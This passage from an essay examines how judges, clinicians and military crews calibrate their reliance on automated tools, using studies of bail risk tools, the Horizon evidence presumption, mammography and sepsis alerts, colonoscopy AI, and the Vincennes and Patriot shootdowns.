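Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the tool would have done alone. It didn't decide bail by itself for any defendant in the trial, so the analysis could only put limits on the answer. The limits were informative because the tool was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases. In most disagreements the judge had released someone the tool would not have, so the researchers could see the outcome. The tool alone would have required bail needlessly much more often than the judge did, and its overall error rate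 for violent crime was significantly higher. They also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse than the judge, though language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

So judges did worse than the tool in one study and better in the other. Both results could be true of the same judge and the same tool, because the studies measured different things. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would misbehave if released.

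| | Released | Released and misbehaved | Detained needlessly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 750 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Tool, releasing as many as the judge | 750 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Tool, with its own stricter cut-off | 640 | 75 | 235 | 310 |

Angelova and colleagues in effect compare the first row with the second, and the tool does better because it predicts more accurately who is riskier. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the first row with the third, counting needless bail as an error equal to missed misconduct. The tool does worse in that comparison because its cut-off is too strict. If a needless detention were given less than about 70% of the weight of a missed offence, even the strict tool would do better than this judge.

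The studies may also have reached different results because they covered different places and tools, and the Wisconsin judge may have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the other city. The Wisconsin figures are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues offer them as an illustration of their method. Still, the table shows why the claim that "the tool is better than the judge" is incomplete without a stated cut-off. Dane County's cut-off came from a formula that accounted for local resources and tolerance for risk. A county that finds its tool too harsh can change the cut-off and keep the same predictions.

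### When the law presumes the machine is right

American bail judges may ignore a risk score. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly, so its output stands unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't.

The rule used to be nearly the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, and the presumption took its place.

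The Post Office scandal showed the harm the presumption could do. The Post Office used a Fujitsu accounting system called Horizon, which is unrelated to Maiers's infant monitor of the same name. When the accounting system showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran it. Computer Weekly reports that courts presumed the figures were accurate until a 2018 High Court case established that errors in Horizon had caused it to show losses that never happened. By then more than 900 people had been convicted based on its figures, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash hundreds of those convictions at once.

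The presumption depends on whether the computer generally works, but a computer that generally works can still be wrong most of the times it reports a rare event. Suppose an accounting system runs 10,000 branches and in one year wrongly reports a large shortfall at 50 of them. It is right about 99.5% of branches. If 20 subpostmasters do steal that year, the system reports 70 large shortfalls, and 50 of the 70 people under suspicion are innocent.

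Convictions also hid the errors. When a court wrongly convicted someone on Horizon's figures, the records showed a theft instead of a software fault, which became false evidence that the system was reliable. This was worse than a bail judge's mistaken detentions, which merely leave no evidence of the mistake. The defendants were best placed to notice the errors, but they had no access to the system's inner workings.

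Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the government asked for views in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a consultation that closed that April. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her complaint that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew the amendment after the debate but pressed the government to act before the bill's next stage. Later that month a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the matter to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The presumption was still in force then.

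Fully restoring section 69 would have drawbacks. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that prosecutors now use computer evidence in everything from complex fraud to driving offences. Proving afresh that a speed camera works in each of thousands of cases would achieve little. A better rule might tie the presumption to the system's record, keeping it for a device with a published error rate from independent tests but not for an accounting system that nobody outside the company has examined.

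### Rules for evidence made by AI

In US federal courts, judges must check that an expert witness's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony. It isn't clear that the same check applies to a machine's conclusion offered without an expert to explain it. American rule-makers have proposed Rule 707, which would hold such conclusions to the same standard as expert testimony.

According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its result. If nobody can explain this, the court should usually reject the result, though in exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, such as convincing tests with a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note directs courts to consider whether anyone independent has evaluated the system and whether its tests resembled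 the case at hand.

The note compares this with the law on human experts. A witness who relies mainly on experience must already explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. An expert with purely tacit judgment would fail this test, however good the judgment was. The draft is somewhat less strict for machines, since it would allow measured accuracy in place of an explanation.

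The rule has stalled. The committee published a first version in August 2025, then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some said there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors and others were already offering AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided to revise the rule and hear from technical experts in the autumn instead of sending it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years from taking effect. Courts elsewhere are also at an early stage. In Ontario, a committee was due to produce the text of its own rules on AI evidence in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

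The American committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. It sees little need for the rule so far, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, reported having dealt with the issue. That figure has the same gap as a bail judge's records, because it would not include a fake good enough to fool everyone in court.

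### AI in judges' own chambers

None of these rules covers judges' own use of AI, which is already common. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, which 30% reported. The judges preferred tools built into familiar legal databases to general ones such as ChatGPT.

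With 112 replies, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Judges with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to answer, and only six appeal judges replied. The survey is better evidence that judges vary in their use of AI than of exactly how much they use it.

Much of that practice is unwritten. Of the judges who answered, 24.1% had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and another 17.6% discouraged its use without forbidding it. About a third permitted it and a fifth banned it. Nearly half said court administrators had provided no training. A law clerk who moves from one judge to another may therefore find a very different threshold for using AI and have to learn it by asking. Some courts are trying to give more guidance. In November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) set up a permanent committee to recommend safeguards and training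 for the state's judges.

Judges get better feedback on legal research than on bail, but here too they are more likely to learn of some errors than others. If an AI tool invents a case, a clerk who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist, and if the clerk doesn't look, the losing side's lawyers probably will. Many of the judges in the survey worried about invented cases, and they are likely to get good at catching them. A tool can also leave out a real precedent that would have changed the result. Unless one of the lawyers knows of it, the judge will decide the case without it and have no reason to think the tool made a mistake.

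## Clinicians: does reliance follow the machine's reliability?

A surgeon who removes an appendix soon learns whether it was inflamed, and a biopsy shows whether a suspicious patch on a mammogram was cancer. Judges get no such feedback when they detain someone needlessly. If experience can teach people to rely on machines in proportion to how reliable the machines are, it should do so in hospitals.

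### An accurate program that few doctors used

*Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates one of the first clinical systems to 1971, when the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at Leeds University developed a program that used Bayes' rule to diagnose acute abdominal pain. Suppose appendicitis is half as common as pain with no serious cause, and pain settles in the lower right of the belly in 70% of patients with appendicitis but only 14% of the others. That symptom is five times as likely with appendicitis, so it raises the odds of appendicitis from 1:2 to 5:2. The program repeated this step for each symptom and each possible disease.

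In 1972 de Dombal's group reported that its program had correctly diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients with acute abdominal pain, while the senior doctor had correctly diagnosed 79.6%. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance in Patients* cites studies in which doctors correctly diagnosed between 40% and 73% of patients with this kind of pain.

The doctors' own work also improved while the trial ran. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial ended. The trial made doctors record symptoms in a standard way and compare diagnoses with outcomes, which may have helped them as much as the program did.

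Few hospitals adopted the program. Someone had to enter many details about a patient in pain, and the symptom frequencies came from Leeds, so they might not hold elsewhere. Forty years later, *A hybrid decision support model to discover informative knowledge* still called computer diagnosis of abdominal pain a challenge for researchers. The program's neglect shows that a machine can be accurate for decades while few doctors rely on it. But it is weak evidence about how well doctors calibrate their reliance, because those who never used the program couldn't have learned from experience to distrust it.

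### A weak tool that spread

Computer-aided detection in mammography had the opposite history. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. American regulators approved it in 1998, and a few years later Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying extra for it. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare screening mammograms.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large test of computer-aided detection software in everyday use. They studied about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American centres. At the seven centres that had adopted the software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The change in the share of cancers that radiologists found was not statistically significant.

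These centres may still have been learning to use the software. Constance Lehman and colleagues addressed that possibility in 2015 with about 625,000 newer, digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and false alarms were about equally common. But the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The study did not assign women at random, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed. Radiologists may also have assumed that an image was clear if the software left it unmarked.

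The people using the software didn't notice because they got too little feedback to detect a loss of this size. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year sees about ten cancers. If the software lowered her detection rate by six points, she would miss one more cancer about every 20 months, and she might never hear of it if the woman later went to another hospital. The insurer also paid for the software whether or not it helped.

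### How alerts teach dismissal

Hospital computers have also warned doctors about drug allergies and dangerous drug combinations for decades. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that doctors typically override about half of these warnings. Published rates are often higher. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

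A high override rate may be reasonable if most alerts are useless. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts at American outpatient clinics and judged whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and 92% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. They overrode 78% of alerts about patients with weak kidneys, but only 12% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. Doctors dismissed both kinds of alert about equally often, although the kidney alerts deserved far more attention.

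Clinicians may have learned how useful alerts are on average and applied the lesson to all of them. Suppose a doctor gets 90 alerts a week of a kind that is right 5% of the time and 10 of a kind that is right 80% of the time. Overall, about one alert in eight is right. If all 100 appear in the same box on the same screen, she will probably learn to dismiss them all and miss about a dozen correct warnings a week, eight of them from the kind that is usually right. This is alert fatigue, in which frequent false alarms make people stop responding to true ones.

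Her experience after closing the box will usually confirm the habit. If ignoring a correct warning harms one patient in 50, the other 49 come to no harm, and to her those 49 correct warnings look like more false alarms.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows that a whole hospital can be in the same position. Epic supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals, and its model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone had independently evaluated it. When Andrew Wong and colleagues did so in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays, they found an AUC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

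Those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have raised alerts for 22 of the 66 and for about 159 patients without sepsis. A nurse who answers every alert will soon learn that seven in eight are false. She is much less likely to learn about the 44 patients the model missed. As the sceptics predict, she could come to distrust the alerts, correctly, but feel somewhat reassured when there isn't one.

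A nurse who ignores every alert to save time is relying on the model too little, because a 12% chance of sepsis justifies a two-minute check. But many alerts gave staff no new information. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. The value of an alert depends on how often it is right when the clinician would otherwise have been wrong, and a hospital can't work that out from the model's accuracy alone.

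### Three departments in one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) turned from the managers who choose AI tools to the radiologists who use them. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. They watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. One department used AI to find lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer), another to find breast cancer on mammograms, and the third to judge the maturity of children's bones.

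In all three, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's answer, which came without an explanation. The AI disagreed with them in most of the cases the researchers watched, but only the chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses in response.

The chest tool often circled spots that the radiologist had passed over. The radiologist would then zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring slices of the scan, change the contrast and look at the patient's older scans. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that suddenly ends may be a nodule. One doctor checked three circled spots that he hadn't marked himself, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation", and found that radiologists felt surer of their diagnosis afterwards even when they had overruled the tool.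 When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician before reluctantly reporting the scan without it.

The breast radiologists also looked at the AI's marks, but only briefly. "I blow so many things off," one said. Each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes per patient. The tool had marked scars and harmless calcium deposits for years, and they expected it to keep doing so. Its maker had updated it many times over those years, though, and published research reported that it detected cancers about as well as trained radiologists. The radiologists also found it hard to use the absence of a mark, since one who was worried by a spot would go ahead with a biopsy even if the tool hadn't marked it.

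In published tests, the bone age tool had agreed with specialists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bones were normal for their age. But it gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, whereas radiologists choose the closest match from a book of standard images set a year apart. When its estimate differed from theirs, the radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and book, and rarely changed their minds. These frequent differences are consistent with the test results, because two estimates can be a year apart and both fall within the normal range.

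The departments didn't differ noticeably in their attitudes to AI, and senior and junior radiologists used it in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three differences that may matter more. The chest radiologists were very unsure of their own readings and believed the tool caught nodules they missed. They were busy, but less rushed than the breast radiologists. A CT scan also gave them hundreds of images to check a disputed spot in, while the bone specialists had one X-ray.

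The study didn't measure which department's patients did better. Lebovitz and colleagues acknowledge that chest radiologists who keep accepting the AI's findings may take on its errors too. In one breast case, a radiologist called a patient back about a spot the AI hadn't marked, and a week later a colleague judged it harmless from new images. This happened fairly often, so the breast radiologists may have been ignoring useful information. Without long-term outcomes, nobody can be sure. But the chest radiologists had a way to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which the other radiologists mostly lacked.

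### A better tool for mammograms

If newer software works, the breast radiologists' habit of dismissing it would do harm. The best evidence that it does work comes from Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

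Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Reading work fell by 44% with AI. The detection and clearance rates are somewhat uncertain because the trial could count only the cancers that someone eventually found.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
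| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared after the trial's follow-up ended, or never. Early detection may save lives, but it leads to needless treatment when the cancer would never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel believes the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

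Distrust that radiologists had learned from the older software could have delayed this benefit. The American breast radiologists, for example, kept applying an old lesson after the tool had changed. Obvious mistakes make such lessons hard to unlearn. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at a health technology company, told Knowable Magazine that one silly false alarm can persuade a doctor that "the AI is not smart".

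However, nobody has measured such a delay. The American hospital used a different tool from the one used in Sweden, and its radiologists may have been right to distrust it. Radiologists who remembered the older software also had good reason to wait for a trial, since hospitals had adopted that software without one and it hadn't helped. If a programme screens 100,000 women a year and AI works there as it did in Sweden, each year of waiting means about 140 fewer cancers found at screening and perhaps 20 more that appear before the next screening. But buying a second useless tool would also have had a cost. Distrust is harder to defend when a hospital already has the better tool and its radiologists ignore it.

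Watching a new version at work may not help clinicians decide how much to rely on it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5%, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Among cancers that only appeared between screenings, both versions gave it to about 45%. A radiologist would see the newer version agree with her more often and might trust it more, but it was no better at picking out the cancers that radiologists miss.

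The Swedish trial's protocol specified which mammograms needed only one reader, much as Utah's pilots specify when a doctor must check a prescription. The main decision about reliance was therefore not up to individual radiologists. They still decided which women to call back, but the trial doesn't show how far they would have trusted the AI without the protocol.

### Wrong advice accepted, right advice ignored

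Experiments can separate over-reliance from under-reliance because the researchers know when the AI is wrong. Sánchez reviews several. In one, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI. In another, ten British breast-screening readers looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023.

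*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and nine doctors on short written cases. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 dermatologists whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, then showed them the AI's advice and let them answer again.

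| Participants | When they saw the AI's answer | Result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | With the mammogram | When the AI was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced | Over-reliance |
| 10 breast-screening readers | With the mammogram | Found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, against 71% without AI | Over-reliance |
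| 68 nurses and doctors | With the written case | Accepted 50% of wrong advice and rejected 16% of correct advice | Mostly over-reliance |
| 223 dermatologists | After giving their own answer | Accuracy rose by 1 point | Under-reliance |
| 50 doctors, half with GPT-4 | When they chose to ask | Scored 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% | Under-reliance |

The dermatologists gained little from the AI's advice. In 1,384 cases a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and they switched to the right answer in only 139. In 569 cases the dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 82. The net gain was 57 right answers out of about 5,350. If they had copied the AI whenever it disagreed with them, they would have gained 815, or about 15 percentage points of accuracy. The more experienced dermatologists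 relied on the AI less.

In the three studies with over-reliance, people saw the AI's answer along with the case. The dermatologists and the American breast radiologists, the clearest examples of under-reliance, had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it complicates the advice to form your own view before looking at the machine's. Doing so probably protects people from the machine's mistakes, but it may also make them stick to their own. The chest radiologists formed their view first and still learned from the AI, perhaps because they could check each disputed spot against independent evidence.

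Clinical experience helped doctors resist wrong advice, as the mammogram ratings show, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose language model gave some wrong advice still reasoned less accurately than those whose model didn't. Since the trial had no untrained doctors, we can't tell whether the course reduced the harm. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm whether doctors thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so some of what we call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

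Unlike in hospital work, no patient was at risk in any of these experiments, and the AI was wrong far more often than most systems in use. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions to win their confidence, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, 11 of the 21 recommendations were wrong, and the participants came from an online panel that did not verify their qualifications.

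That experiment is still useful because participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right. They got the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, but they still accepted half of the wrong advice. One likely reason is that the errors had no pattern to learn. A nurse who finds out that the AI was wrong about one patient's chest pain learns little about whether it is right about the next patient's rash.

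Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by their own report, but often accepted the wrong ones anyway. Reported trust may therefore be a poor guide to reliance, yet much of the other research depends on it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so mainly by asking people how much they trusted the system. A hospital that surveys its staff in this way may wrongly conclude that their reliance matches the system's reliability.

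Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians in Atlanta. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. The question did not suggest that the AI was less accurate for sicker patients. If a mistake would do these patients more harm, a stricter threshold for trust makes sense even when the machine is equally accurate. The online workers in Lubars and Tan's survey did not clearly show this caution, so clinicians may have a better sense of how much harm errors can do. But the patients were hypothetical, and a doctor in a hurry may act differently.

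Some results can't be given either label until someone decides how bad each kind of error is. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test with 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, radiologists missed 23 more cancers but raised 71 fewer false alarms, so following the AI made their decisions worse if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Without AI, the radiologists suspected cancer much more readily in the test than they do in ordinary screening, and using the AI seems to have moved them back towards their usual threshold.

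Kottler proposes tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 of its answers in 100, someone should talk to her. This would catch gross over-reliance, but it wouldn't show whether a radiologist rejects the right answers or the wrong ones. One who accepts 95 in 100 could have rejected exactly the five errors, or she could have rejected five correct answers and accepted all five errors, making ten mistakes. Kottler also wants radiologists to know when a tool fails, for instance that it is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A hospital can measure and record that failure rate, and a newcomer can use it on the first day.

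### Colonoscopy with the machine switched off

Bainbridge warned that people who supervise a machine may lose the skill they need to take over from it. Researchers can test for this in colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI can mark possible growths live on the screen. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez cites, it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by helping doctors find small adenomas.

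*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The paper compares 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

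Other changes might explain the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference.

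The results with AI switched on make lost skill a less convincing explanation. After AI arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a change of habit and might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

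Later studies have not found the same fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations at first and 39.5% with AI. After the AI was taken away the figure was 36.3%, but once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, it was about the same as at the start. These doctors kept none of the gain they had made with the AI, much like de Dombal's colleagues fifty years earlier. Experienced doctors' results barely changed throughout.

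*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 commentary, describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before they used AI got better at it, even when working without AI, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The research team included developers of the AI system, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

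The Norwegian result doesn't fully contradict the Polish one, since the two studies counted different things. A doctor who started to overlook tiny adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. Doctors in Poland found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any growths they began to miss were probably less dangerous.

A doctor would struggle to notice such a loss in his own work. If his detection rate fell from 28% to 22%, he would need about 800 examinations before the change and 800 after to have a good chance of distinguishing the drop from bad luck. A department that pools its doctors' records can collect that many in months, provided it sometimes switches the AI off.

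## Militaries: can rare and hurried decisions teach a threshold?

A hospital can find out within months whether its doctors are missing more adenomas, because they examine patients every day. Armed forces seldom make real decisions about when to fire on an aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence missile fired in only about eleven engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. Militaries therefore learn mostly from exercises, inquiries and a few disasters, and what they learn depends a good deal on which disaster they study.

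### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many aircraft at once but leaves the crew to decide what kind of aircraft they are. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft.

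| Minutes after detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian identification code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" and checked airline schedules |
| 3 | Climbing through 6,000 feet, still sending only the civilian code | Announced a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 4 | Climbing through 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer suggested an airliner |
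| 5 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire |
| 6 | 15 miles away at about 11,000 feet, still climbing | Began to report that it was descending |
| 7 | 10 miles away at about 13,000 feet, still climbing | The captain fired two missiles |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor who saw it had left his equipment aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the equipment may have picked up a military plane on the ground.

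One sailor kept reporting a descent that never happened, though his screen showed the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit. The investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the sailor might also have confused altitude with range. The captain's air defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. He later said that the data meant nothing to him because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

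Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, thought it probably made no difference, because the aircraft was ignoring warnings and could have attacked from 13,000 feet.

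Experience had misled the captain too. He had noticed that airliners in the Gulf flew along the centre line of their air corridors, and this one was three or four miles off it, though still well inside the 20-mile-wide corridor. The pattern he had noticed was real, but learning how often harmless aircraft depart from it would have taken far longer than his few weeks there.

An earlier attack on another ship may also have influenced the captain. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, and American commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on the captain's decision. The lesson the navy drew from the Stark, which had waited too long, probably made it easier for him to fire too soon.

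At the time, TIME's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) disputes that kind of explanation and traces this and later military accidents partly to how militaries buy systems and develop software. The investigation gives this view some support. The machine's data was correct, but the crew had to look in the right place to find it. The large screens that senior officers watched could not show altitude, and the identification equipment did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected.

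### Patriot

Patriot crews in 2003 had the opposite problem of trusting a machine that was wrong. In its semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft.

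On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot system in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado descending to land as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its crew saw the missile's symbol coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot had sent the aircraft an identification signal and received no reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

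The British inquiry found that the army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have.

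An American military news release, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification of the jet to its failed transponder. The British inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributing factors, which also included Patriot's software, training and rules. An air force that blamed only the transponder would fix its aircraft without changing how much the crews trusted Patriot.

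After the Tornado, some commanders tried to add a human check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley writes that on 2 April, radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at a command centre ordered launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order made them fire. There was no missile at the predicted point, and the interceptor locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

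The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a somewhat different official account, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that, according to the investigation, soldiers broke procedures when they readied the launchers, though the published summary didn't say how. In both versions, the safeguard failed because people misunderstood what they were seeing or what their order would do.

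### How convincing is a missile symbol?

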